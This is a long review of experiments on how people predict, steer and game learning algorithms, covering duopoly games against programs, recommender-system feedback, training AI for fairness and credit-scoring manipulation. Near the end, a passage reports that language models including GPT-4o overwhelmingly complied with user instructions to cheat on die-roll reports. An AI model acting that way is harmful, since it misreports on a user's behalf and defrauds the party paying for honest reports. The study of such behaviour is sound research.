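There were 16 passages, 11 of which contained a mistranslation that would spoil the answer. A participant who accepted everything would have scored −6 points, and one who replaced everything would have scored 0. If every passage had four sentences and at most one mistranslated sentence, a participant who made no mistakes would have scored 159. Participants averaged about 45, so they knew something about where the translator went wrong, but far from everything.

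Participants' scores rose over time, but only if they knew some French. People with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers did well from the start. Those with only basic French got no better at finding the bad sentences and tended to replace more sentences to avoid the penalty.

People learned most readily from surface cues, such as English that sounded incomplete or unnatural. They also got better at dealing with errors caused by noisy speech or similar-sounding words. They had much more trouble learning from the topic. The translator did worse on sports than on science, and participants knew that every passage would be about one or the other, but they made little use of this. People in the feed experiment failed in much the same way, relying on features that stood out and missing less obvious regularities.

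Han and colleagues also tried two kinds of help. Highlighting suspected errors raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 70%, but lowered the average score from 47 to 39, because participants often paid to replace whatever was highlighted. A written transcript of the French raised the share of correct answers to 68% and the average score to 50. Each version had only 15 participants, so these differences are tentative. The results by participants' level of French are even less certain, since each level had only four to seven people.

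### Predicting a rule that stays put

Han and colleagues' participants learned about the translator, but neither it nor the feeds, the trivia agent and the chatbots retrained on what participants did during the test. People had to discover a current rule and never had to work out how their own answers would change it. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that real users form their theories over weeks or months, often while the algorithm is changing.

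Suppose two video services both fill tonight's queue according to how long a viewer has watched each channel, but one updates the totals after every video and the other once a year. A viewer who has figured out how the queue is filled will predict both queues equally well. But if she stops a video early to see less of that channel tomorrow, this will work only on the service that updates after every video, and she can't tell from tonight's queue which one that is.

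Similarly, some of the dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' study had a good idea of what the dog could do but were wrong about how it learned.

Judging by the feed experiment, a learning procedure should usually be harder to recognise than a ranking rule, because an app prints the number of likes under each post but doesn't show how much a skip counts or when the next update is due. Still, a rough version of the procedure, that watching something brings more of it, is both visible to users and simple. Similarly, Popowski and colleagues think personalised feeds may be quite predictable because people can expect the feed to pick what they like, but their study did not test any such feeds.

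## Experiments in which people play against a learning program

In a game against a learning program, a person's choices affect what the program does next, so an experimenter can test whether people steer the program, not only whether they predict it. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) did this with a simple market in *Rage Against the Machines*. Each participant managed one of two firms selling the same product, and a computer managed the other. In each of 40 rounds, both firms chose how much to produce, and the participant then saw both outputs and both profits.

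Participants were told that the other firm was a program that chose its output by a fixed method, without access to their current choice. They weren't told that the program followed one of five learning rules. There were 681 first-time players and 580 repeat plays. Most people played over the internet for a place on a public high-score table, while 50 came to a laboratory in Bonn and earned about €10 each in half an hour.

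### The market in numbers

A unit costs 1 to make, and the price falls by 1 for every unit that either firm produces. If the participant makes $q$ units and the program makes $r$, her profit is

$$(p-1)\,q, \qquad \text{where } p = \max\{109 - q - r,\; 0\}$$

If both firms make 36 units, the price is 37 and each earns 1,296. This is the equilibrium, because neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

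If the program always produces the quantity that would have been most profitable against the participant's last output, $q$, it makes $(108-q)/2$ units. When she makes 54 units every round, it makes 27. The price is then 28, and she becomes the Stackelberg leader, earning 1,458 while the program earns 729.

In the first round that she makes 54 units, the program is still making 36, so she earns 972, which is 324 less than before. After that she earns 162 more than before in every round, so she recovers the loss in two rounds. To keep this gain, she has to keep making 54 units. With the program at 27, she could earn 1,640 in a single round by cutting her output to 41, but the program would raise its output in the next round.

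### Five hidden rules

The program just described is the best-responder. Fictitious play chooses the best reply to all of the participant's past outputs, so it adjusts more slowly. The imitator copies whichever firm earned more in the last round. The trial-and-error program moves its output 4 units at a time in one direction while its profit rises, and reverses direction when its profit falls. The reinforcement learner picks its output at random, but favours outputs that have earned it a lot so far and outputs close to those.

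In a pilot, participants found it too easy to guess the rules that involved no chance. Dürsch and colleagues therefore added random errors, typically a couple of units, to the first three rules and made the trial-and-error program go the wrong way a fifth of the time.

### How many people led

Participants made 48 units a round on average and the programs made 34. Against the best-responder, people were ahead almost from the start.

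Dürsch and colleagues counted someone as a leader if she made at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds.

| Program | Leaders, first-timers | Leaders, repeat plays | Average output of cash-paid participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-responder | 19% | 32% | 48.7 |
| Trial and error | 14% | 25% | 38.5 |
| Fictitious play | 13% | 11% | 41.3 |
| Reinforcement learner | 15% | 14% | 42.8 |
| Imitator | 15% | 11% | 40.3 |

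The first-timers' figures are weaker evidence of strategic teaching than they look, because about as many people led against the imitator, where leading backfires, as against the programs where it works. Some of these leaders probably just liked to produce a lot. The repeat plays are more informative, because leading became more common against the best-responder and the trial-and-error program, which people could exploit by leading, and less common against the imitator. But internet players decided whether to come back and could choose the same opponent again, so part of the rise may come from successful leaders returning.

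Leading also works against fictitious play, but it takes patience. Suppose a player makes 36 units for ten rounds and then switches to 54. In the next round, the best-responder would drop from 36 units to 27, but fictitious play would drop only to about 35, because one round barely changes the player's average output. She would need 20 rounds at 54 units, half the game, just to get back to earning 1,296 a round, so it isn't surprising that few people kept it up.

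People playing for the first time beat the best-responder, fictitious play and trial and error, but on average they earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit. Producing a lot hurts the other firm more than it helps your own, unless the other firm cuts its output soon enough. When people played again, they averaged more than the equilibrium profit against the best-responder and fictitious play.

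Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player with perfect foresight, who knew exactly what the program would produce, including its random errors, and always chose the most profitable reply for that round. Against the best-responder, this player ends up near the equilibrium, because two firms that keep replying to each other's output converge there. People in repeat plays earned more than the simulated player against the best-responder, the trial-and-error program and the reinforcement learner. Since they couldn't have predicted the programs any better, Dürsch and colleagues conclude that people must have gained by influencing what the programs did later. This result is the experiment's best evidence that steering a learner and predicting it are separate skills.

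### A cycle that beat the leader's profit

One participant found something better than steady leadership. Playing against the best-responder, this person repeated the outputs 108, 70, 54 and 42, with slight variations. Leaving out the random errors, the cycle works like this:

| Participant makes | Program makes | Price | Participant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | 0 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 39 | 2,660 |
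| 54 | 19 | 36 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 40 | 1,638 |

In each row, the program's output is its best reply to the participant's output in the row above. The cycle repeats, so the program's output in the first row is its reply to the last. Flooding the market with 108 units drives the program out for the next round, and the participant earns good profits in the three rounds after the flood as the program returns to the market. The four profits average 1,520, compared with 1,458 for a steady leader. The best possible cycle of whole-number outputs is 108, 68, 54, 41, which gives an average profit of 1,522.

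The participant had played the best-responder three times and described how they made their decisions as "tried to trick him" and "tricked him". So this was deliberate, though the comments don't show whether the participant worked out the program's rule or found the cycle by experimenting.

The trick depends on the price in this market never falling below zero, which limits the loss from flooding the market to 108. If the price could go negative, that round would lose 3,564 and the cycle would average 656. *Dynamic Exploitation of Myopic Best Response* proves that in a broad class of games, the best plan against such a program changes steadily in one direction. It gives this kind of duopoly, with prices that can't go negative, as an exception in which the best plan is a cycle.

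How well the cycle works also depends on the program's learning rule. A program using fictitious play would respond to the whole mixture of the participant's outputs and settle at about 26 units. The same cycle would then earn her an average of only about 980 a round, far less than she could earn by producing 36 units every round. This simpler plan eventually works against both programs, so a participant who can't tell which one she is facing does better with it.

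Dürsch and colleagues describe sophisticated patterns like this as not very frequent. The cycle did not rank first even among plays against the best-responder. A player who produced 55 units in each of the 40 rounds finished four places higher in the overall ranking, because the program's random errors happened to be favourable.

### Why nobody beat the imitator

Both firms earn the same profit per unit, so whenever the price is above the unit cost, the firm that makes more earns more. Suppose the participant makes 54 units and the imitator makes 40. She earns 756 and it earns 560. In the next round the imitator also makes 54, the price drops to 1, and neither firm earns anything. If she then cuts back to 27, she earns 729 and the imitator earns 1,458. The imitator has no better result to copy, so it keeps making 54.

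So a player can get ahead for only one round at a time, and she can't easily undo the damage. Average profits against the imitator were less than half of those against the best-responder, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs. Even the best players failed to reach the equilibrium profit. Some people learned to keep their output low, apparently to avoid giving the imitator a high output to copy. Only 1% of first-timers kept to 30 units or fewer in each of the first five rounds against it, but people did so in 16% of repeat plays.

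The imitator was hard to exploit, but its own profits fell over the course of the game along with those of its opponents. Fictitious play was the most successful of the five programs. Its profits settled at more than 1,000 a round even though people exploited it, so a designer who cared about the firm's earnings would have been better off with a program that people could exploit a little.

### The highest scores were mostly luck

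Nine of the ten highest scores came from games against the reinforcement learner. The top player averaged 2,117 a round, far above what a leader can earn, because the program had got stuck at about 10 units. The most profitable reply to 10 units is 49, which earns 2,401, and the player made roughly that. The player, when asked how they had made their decisions, wrote "π mal Daumen", a German expression for a rule of thumb.

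The program's starting values help explain how it could get stuck. It began with a weight of 78 on each of its 110 possible outputs. The program adds each profit in full to the weight of the output that earned it and in part to the weights of outputs up to five units away. After a first-round profit of 1,000, there is therefore a nearly 50% chance that its next output will be within five units of the first. A program that earns well at a low output early on may keep choosing low outputs for the rest of the game.

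A participant can make large outputs unprofitable for the program but can't control which outputs it tries. On average, people earned less against the reinforcement learner than against the best-responder, and less than the equilibrium profit. From the high-score table alone, the reinforcement learner would have seemed the easiest program to exploit.

(At least one participant found another way to get a high score. Dürsch and colleagues report that this person hacked their system and tried to manipulate the table.)

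### Money, and human opponents

People who played for cash were less aggressive, averaging 42 units compared with 49 for people who played on the internet. To find out why, Dürsch and colleagues ran further laboratory sessions that paid participants either a fixed €10 or nothing. Both groups averaged about 48 units, so the difference came from tying pay to performance, not from the laboratory setting. When pay depended on performance, people still produced nearly 49 units against the best-responder, but they came much closer to the equilibrium against the trial-and-error program.

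Participants also treated programs differently from people. Cash-paid participants who faced programs produced on average 17% more than the equilibrium output, while players in a similar experiment with two human players produced 9% less. The comparison is rough because the experiment with two human players used a slightly different market and lasted 25 rounds. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about being fair to other people, expect them to retaliate, or think they are harder to fool.

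People may also feel less obliged to be nice to a machine. In nine experiments with social dilemmas, games in which a player can profit from someone else's cooperation, participants expected AI partners to cooperate as much as humans would, but exploited the AI partners more. This is evidence that people are willing to exploit an AI, but it doesn't show that anyone understood how the AI learned.

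Terracol and Vaksmann (2009) found strong evidence that people also use strategic teaching when they play against each other. In their laboratory game, the more persistent teachers could reach the outcome they wanted at their opponents' expense.

### Learners that people did not exploit

*Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence* (Shachat and Swarthout, 2008) reports a much less dramatic result. In one of its two games, a pursuer and an evader each choose Left or Right. The pursuer wins 1 from the evader if both choose Left and 2 if both choose Right. Otherwise neither player wins anything. In equilibrium both choose Left two thirds of the time, and the pursuer wins an average of 0.67 a round. In the other game, each player chooses between a gamble and a safe payoff.

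Pairs of people played each other for 23 rounds. Then, without telling them, the experimenters replaced each person's opponent with one of two learning programs, both fitted to the play of earlier human pairs. One was a reinforcement learner, and the other also took account of what the action it didn't choose would have earned.

Shachat and Swarthout report that people played against the programs mostly as they did against other people, although those in the pursuer's role changed their behaviour. The programs were better than people at detecting when an opponent departed from equilibrium, but they adjusted their own play too little to profit from it. When one participant chose the safe option every time, the program played the best response in only about 70% of rounds.

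Because the pursuit game is zero-sum, people won whatever the programs lost. Human pursuers won about 0.72 a round from the second program and 0.68 from the reinforcement learner, compared with 0.67 from human evaders. Only the gain against the second program was statistically significant. Shachat and Swarthout attribute it to the program choosing too randomly, not to clever play by the participants.

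This is consistent with the duopoly experiment. The participants in the zero-sum game thought they were still playing the same person, so they had no reason to look for a learning rule, and the learners they faced changed their behaviour only slightly from round to round. The participants also had less to gain, because the theorems on exploiting learners imply that a player in a zero-sum game can't expect much more than the equilibrium payoff against a well-designed learner.

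People can exploit a badly designed learner. In a 2001 experiment by Giorgio Coricelli, which Shachat and Swarthout summarise, people played a zero-sum game with four actions against two versions of fictitious play. They won significantly more often than people do against each other. David Messick had found in 1967 that people won substantially more than the equilibrium payoff against fictitious play, and more still when the program remembered only the last five rounds.

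A hypothetical game of matching pennies shows why fictitious play is vulnerable. The program wins if the coins match, so it always shows whichever side the person has shown more often. If she has shown heads five times and tails four, it will show heads, and she wins by showing tails. The counts are then level and the program has to guess, so she wins the next round half the time. By keeping a simple tally and continuing this way, she will win three quarters of the rounds on average.

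People seem to need a clear pattern of this sort to exploit a program. In an earlier study, Shachat and Swarthout had people play the pursuit game against programs that mixed their choices in fixed proportions and never learned. People exploited the programs only when the proportions were more than 15% from the equilibrium. A learning program that drifts by smaller amounts may be safe from exploitation because people don't notice the drift.

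In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) had people play a zero-sum game against a program that always played the equilibrium mixture. Only a minority of participants played in line with the equilibrium themselves. But every action in this game earns the same on average against such an opponent, so people had little reason to settle on any particular way of playing.

### When the program also models the person

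In a later study, *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi told 76 people that their opponent would adapt to their choices, then had them play 100 rounds against each of two programs. One program used fictitious play. The other also considered how its own past moves would affect the person's next move, just as a strategic user considers how their moves will affect a learner.

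Both players in the game earn the same in equilibrium, but one player's largest prize comes from the action she should choose most often, while the other's comes from the action she should choose least often. People in the first role won more against the simple program than against the sophisticated one, while people in the second role did about equally well against both. People in the second role apparently found it hard to resist the large prize, so an opponent that was easier to exploit didn't help them.

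Griessinger and colleagues also compared participants' choices with several models of learning. A model of a player who considers her own influence on the opponent fitted most people best, while simpler models fitted about a third better. This suggests that many people take some account of how the other side learns, even with three seconds for each choice. But a model can fit someone's choices without describing how she thought, and being strategic in this sense didn't guarantee higher winnings.

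A program can also steer the person playing against it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, paired people with programs following strategies that force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' scores. The programs did control the people's rewards in this way. The people adapted to the programs, whose policies stayed fixed.

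### Language models as opponents

Recent experiments use language models as opponents, but most address a different question. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier (2026) discusses a preprint on strategic games. According to its title, people expect "rationality and cooperation" from language models in these games. Expecting rationality may make people less inclined to try to trick the model, while expecting cooperation may make them more inclined to.

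The evidence on whether people or language models win is mixed. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that humans outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* describes research in which language models beat people at games that reward thinking several steps ahead, but failed to spot dominant strategies, which are actions that are best whatever the opponent does.

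A language model can respond to earlier moves in its context, but playing a game does not normally change its parameters. Beating the model therefore mainly shows that people can anticipate its current behaviour. It provides little evidence about whether they could influence the next version by how they play against or rate this one. Results may also go out of date when a stronger model appears.

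### From a duopoly to a music service

The duopoly experiment shows that some people can steer a learner without knowing its rule, which is evidence against the claim that learning systems are generally too opaque to exploit. But the participants had nearly ideal conditions. They knew exactly how outputs turned into profits for both firms, saw the program's response within seconds, and could try again. In one version, they could look back only at the previous round, and their average output against the best-responder fell from 52 units to 49. Dürsch and colleagues think a longer record probably makes teaching easier. Music listeners, by contrast, don't get a record of their past skips and what the service did after each one.

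Dürsch and colleagues recruited participants partly through newsgroups on economics, mathematics and psychology, so the sample was not a cross-section of the public. They also told everyone at the start that the opponent was an algorithm, which a user of a real service might not have in mind when skipping a song.

Each participant also played against a separate learner. Suppose instead that the best-responder ran the rival firm in 100 separate markets and chose a single output for all of them, as the best response to the average output of its 100 opponents. If 99 participants made 36 units and one made 54, the average would be 36.18, and the program would lower its output from 36 units to 35.91. The participant who made 54 would earn about 977 a round, instead of the 1,296 she would have earned by making 36 like the others.

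## Whether people change their input when they know a system learns from it

The duopoly players were competing against a rival and for a place on a high-score table, whereas people listening to music mostly want to hear music and may never think about what the service is learning from them. To find out whether they do, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual, which left 657.

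Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead within it. The songs came at random from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres. To get a baseline, the researchers asked everyone to behave in the first session as they would on a service like Spotify.

The researchers varied what participants read at two points. At the start, half read that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people like in general. Before the second session, some people in each half read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest read nothing new.

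A sincere listener should behave the same way whichever of these descriptions she reads. The table shows how much each description changed people's behaviour on average.

| | Read that likes and dislikes count more | Read that listening time counts more | Expected recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within 5 seconds | no clear change | no clear change | +3.0 |
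| Other clicks on the player | no clear change | no clear change | +6.9 |
| Average time per song | no clear change | no clear change | shorter |
| Variation in time per song | slightly less | slightly more | less |

People who had read about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in five minutes, compared with 6.4 for people who had read about listening time. Cen and colleagues give the ratio as 1.9 in their summary, but it is about 1.8 when calculated from these averages.

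The lower figure is more interesting because the instructions about listening time didn't mention likes. People who read them still rated about three fewer songs than people who read nothing new. Presumably the people who read nothing new assumed from using other music services that ratings matter, while those who read about listening time decided that ratings mattered less.

People changed their listening much less than their clicking. A strategic listener who believes that listening time counts should play her favourites for longer and cut other songs short, so her times should vary more even if the average stays the same. Participants' times did vary slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People may have changed their listening less because changing how long you listen reduces your enjoyment more than a click does.

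### The promise of recommendations

People who expected recommendations rated more songs, skipped more quickly and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these listeners were sifting through the music to give the algorithm more feedback, instead of staying with songs they enjoyed. If so, they gave up some enjoyment now for better music later, as the definition of a strategic user requires.

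The two parts of the experiment didn't reinforce each other, which surprised the researchers. People who expected recommendations and had just read that listening time counts had the most reason to vary their listening time, but they mostly acted like everyone else who expected recommendations, rating more songs and varying their listening less. Cen and colleagues suggest that people already believed likes were the best way to influence a music service and acted on that belief. If they're right, a belief picked up from Spotify partly overrode a description that people had read a few minutes earlier. It's also possible that the promise of recommendations made people more interested in the task, so they clicked on everything more.

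The promise of recommendations had a larger effect on people who use music services more than once a week. They rated 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, while less frequent users rated 1.5 more. That fits the idea that people were trying to get better recommendations, since frequent listeners probably value them more. Young people were not consistently more strategic than older ones, although the researchers had expected them to be.

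### Were they just pleasing the experimenter?

A participant who reads that an algorithm uses likes may think the researchers want her to click "like". Psychologists call this a demand effect. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to think it doesn't explain their results.

Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so nobody could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. That description didn't say which behaviours mattered, yet the promise of recommendations affected everything the researchers measured. People also changed behaviours that their instructions never mentioned. For example, those who had read about listening time gave fewer ratings. Responses also differed by age. Expecting recommendations led people under 35 to make 5.6 more quick skips, and older people 1.3 more. Older people seemed to respond more by rating songs, although that difference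 between the ages was not statistically significant.

The argument from the drop in ratings is the best of these, because it's hard to see why a participant who wanted to please would stop rating songs. The argument from the promise of recommendations is weaker, because the participants who were promised them had also read that the study was testing an algorithm that learns people's tastes, and a helpful participant might well respond by giving it lots of feedback. The argument from age has a similar problem, since older and younger people may disagree about what is helpful. So a wish to please could explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

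### Adapting to a described learner

None of this shows that anybody can steer a music service, because the songs were random and nothing participants did could affect what they heard next. The researchers needed random songs because, if the songs had depended on people's clicks, the groups would have heard different ones, and nobody could have told whether the songs or the instructions caused the differences in behaviour. But participants were therefore adapting to a learner that existed, during the sessions, only in the instructions. They got no sign of whether skipping a song made any difference, whereas a duopoly player who flooded the market saw the program cut its output in the next round.

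The experiment isn't evidence of exploitation either, because participants' goals matched the supposed algorithm's objective and nobody could gain by making anyone else worse off. Most of what people did looks like an attempt to communicate more clearly. They rated more songs, got through them faster and used the signals they thought would count.

### What people say they do elsewhere

After the listening sessions, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs from one session to the next. This was more common among people who had read something new about the algorithm, by 23 percentage points for likes and 16 for listening time. But some people who had read nothing new and expected no recommendations also reported a change, so some of the 53% may have changed only because they were getting used to the player.

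The researchers also asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in everyday life. They had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten sessions, and on average it classed 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% has a standard deviation of 19 points, so ChatGPT seems to have sorted the answers quite differently from one session to the next. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to get similar songs, which makes it easier to say yes. The 47% is therefore a rough figure, and the researchers warn that their sample may not represent the general population.

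People's own descriptions are more informative than the percentage. One participant hated the Blink-182 song that came up in the study but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear similar bands. Another leaves a playlist running for a day or two to get more recommendations in that genre. Some open links in private browsing mode or keep spare YouTube accounts so that a video sent by a friend won't affect their recommendations. One person googles products to see ads for them. To avoid being pigeonholed by YouTube, one user clicks "like" on videos they dislike and "dislike" on videos they enjoy, and leaves the room while something plays.

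The thumbs-up for Blink-182 misstated the listener's opinion of the music but correctly indicated what the listener wanted from the service. The YouTube user does try to mislead the service, but only to get a more varied feed. None of the answers that Cen and colleagues quote describes an attempt to benefit at other users' expense.

Such signals can still mislead a service. Cen and colleagues give the example of a platform that tests a new algorithm and finds that people click "like" more often. The platform would normally adopt the algorithm, but people may prefer the old recommendations and be clicking more to push the new algorithm towards something better.

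The participants' answers about everyday life depend on memory, as do those in the survey by Haupt and colleagues. People may remember a time they skipped a song to influence their recommendations and forget the many times they skipped one without thinking about the system.

### Changing what other people see

Many services use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. A thumbs-up can therefore affect strangers' recommendations. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The online sample was small, but it suggests that the practice isn't rare.

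The motive for changing input can be political. Some users believe that platforms suppress posts by marginalised people, so they like and comment on those posts to spread them further. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to promote books by marginalised authors.

Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with reading records from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on altered records. In these, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books had also added one of ten niche books to their shelves, along with older books by the same authors. Recommendations improved significantly for readers who would have preferred the niche books, and the system's overall accuracy hardly changed.

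The simulation involved no real readers, and an actual campaign would struggle to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. It does show that insincere input can improve a system's recommendations for some people while hardly worsening them overall. In the mathematical model behind the simulation, a successful campaign even benefits a platform that aims only for engagement, because the protesters interact more than they otherwise would.

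### Paying to make an AI fair

People who train an AI for a service they'll never use can't improve their own recommendations by training it, but they may still care how it behaves. Economists commonly use the ultimatum game to measure how much money people will give up for fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers below about 30% of the total, even though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

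Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people respond to 24 offers for splitting \$10, half from an AI and half from other people. The offers gave participants between \$1 and \$6. About half of the 213 people analysed knew that their choices would train an AI that they would meet again in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. This group rejected more offers of \$3 or less than the other participants did. They didn't treat the AI's offers differently from the human ones.

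This could be strategic teaching, like the shopper's refusal to pay \$8. If an AI learns that people turn down \$2, it may offer them \$4 next time. To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 339 recruits, in which some people knew that only *other* participants would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training the AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than people who weren't training an AI. Personal gain therefore can't fully explain why people reject more unfair offers when they are training an AI.

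But participants sacrificed very little money. The researchers picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it. Rejecting \$3 therefore cost someone 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less principled if more money were at stake.

The participants also had no information about how the AI would learn, and the effect of rejecting a low offer depends on that. An AI that copies the participant would learn to reject low offers. One trained to maximise its own earnings as a proposer would learn to offer the least that people will accept, which may be less than a fair offer.

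The main follow-up, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports five experiments in which people again changed their choices to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. When people returned to play again, knowing that their choices would not train an AI, those who had trained one before kept up the changed behaviour.

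That counts against the view that these people are calculating teachers, because a calculating teacher would go back to taking the money. Treiman and colleagues call the new behaviour a habit. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the researchers didn't ask them about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, suggests there that the training may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers: "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences."

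*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this in three later experiments by making fairness unprofitable in the future as well as the present. The AI was learning to *respond* to offers that the participants or other people would make in a later session. Participants who would face the AI themselves could earn the most by accepting every offer, since they would collect the money now and teach the AI to accept stingy offers from them later. Participants still rejected unfair offers.

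Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than deliberation when they train an AI. But someone who had thought carefully and wanted a fair AI would also have rejected the unfair offers, so the result is better evidence that people weren't acting out of self-interest than that they weren't deliberating. Either way, they passed up a fairly obvious chance to exploit a system that was learning from them.

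An AI trained on the choices people make when they know it will learn from them would be fairer than one trained on their ordinary choices. But Lauren Treiman, who led the research, warns that "other people might have different agendas".

### Choosing data that teaches a machine to cheat

Some people will teach a machine to make false reports for them if they earn more money that way. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60 cents.

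In the first experiment, with 597 people, some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to leave it to a machine. They instructed it in one of three ways:

| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
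| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and the results were nearly the same.

People who trained the machine chose from three sets of example reports of die rolls. The reports always matched the rolls in one set, were always six in another, and were sometimes higher than the roll but never lower in the third. Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group how a machine trained on each set would behave, and the most common answers were correct. So people could predict how the training data would affect the machine's behavior, at least with a simple task and ready-made data.

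Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how responsible people feel for cheating. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to state the lie explicitly, while someone who picks a set of examples or turns a dial can leave the details to the machine and feel less responsible. This complicates the argument that opacity protects a learning system, because a vague link between input and behaviour may make the system harder to control but also make users feel freer to misuse it.

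Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have passed as honest 14% of the time, about as often as the real participants. A person who chose at random among the three sets of examples would have passed 33% of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they analysed the size of the reported rolls, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, since random settings would also inflate the reports. Honesty was also lower among people who wrote explicit rules than among those who reported for themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected, and that comparison is less open to this objection.

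This is exploitation in a different sense from the shopper's, because the machine did what the participant wanted and the researchers lost money by paying for false reports. The result shows that people are willing to use training data dishonestly. It is weaker evidence about whether they could do so with a system that belongs to someone else and also learns from thousands of other users.

In a further experiment, 390 people wrote plain-language instructions for both a human assistant and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account, and people did not ask for significantly more of it from the machine. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, about half of the human assistants stayed honest, even though they would earn more by complying. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly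 complied. Those models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard that Köbis and colleagues tried was a strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating, which is hard to scale because somebody has to foresee each kind and ban it.

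## How much knowing the rule helps people game it

The music listeners read about an algorithm that never affected what they heard, so acting on what they read gained them nothing. To measure how much knowing a rule helps people, an experimenter has to pay them according to a real rule and show it to only some of them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe such an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), and revise the analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

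The researchers imitated "digital credit" apps, which decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital credit loan. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people according to what it predicted about them. One message offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about \$10) if the app classified them as high earners.

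Some participants saw only that offer. Others also saw the formula in plain language, along with sliders that showed what a given number of calls and texts would pay. Focus groups had struggled with decimals, according to the study's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), so the app used whole numbers, such as 5 shillings for every ten calls. The formula did not learn from what people did in these weeks, so the experiment tests how well people game a current rule and provides little evidence on whether they can steer a system that learns.

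### The price of an extra text

Before writing any formulas, the researchers measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks a participant's pay didn't depend on how she used her phone, which revealed her natural behaviour. In others the app offered a random amount for changing one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every call she received.

Suppose she naturally sends $\underline{x}$ texts a week, and sending $x$ instead costs her $\frac{1}{2}c(x-\underline{x})^2$ in money and bother. If the app pays $\beta$ per text, she does best by sending

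$$x^* = \underline{x} + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

The researchers could work out $c$ from how much people changed their behavior for each cent offered. For sending texts, $c$ was 0.035, which means that a cent per text would produce about 29 more texts a week. For making calls, it was 0.48, so a cent per call would produce about two more calls a week. Receiving calls was harder to change than making them, and the average length of evening calls hardly changed.

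People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, and those who called themselves good with technology found it about 9% easier than the rest.

### Choosing weights that survive gaming

An ordinary formula gives weight to whatever predicts income when nobody is trying to look rich. The robust formula uses the weights that will predict best *after* people respond to them. With one behaviour, it minimises

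$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i-\alpha-\beta\left(\underline{x}_i+\frac{\beta}{c_i}\right)\right)^2\right]$$

where $y_i$ is what the designer would like to pay person $i$ and $\alpha$ is a constant.

An invented example shows what this does. Let natural behaviour have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the correct weight be 1 when nobody games. A weight of $\beta$ raises person $i$'s payment by $\beta^2/c_i$ through gaming. If everyone had the same $c$, the designer could subtract this amount from every payment and lose no accuracy. But suppose $1/c_i$ varies between people with a variance of 0.5 and has nothing to do with what they deserve. After she subtracts the average, her remaining error is

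$$(1-\beta)^2 + 0.5\,\beta^4$$

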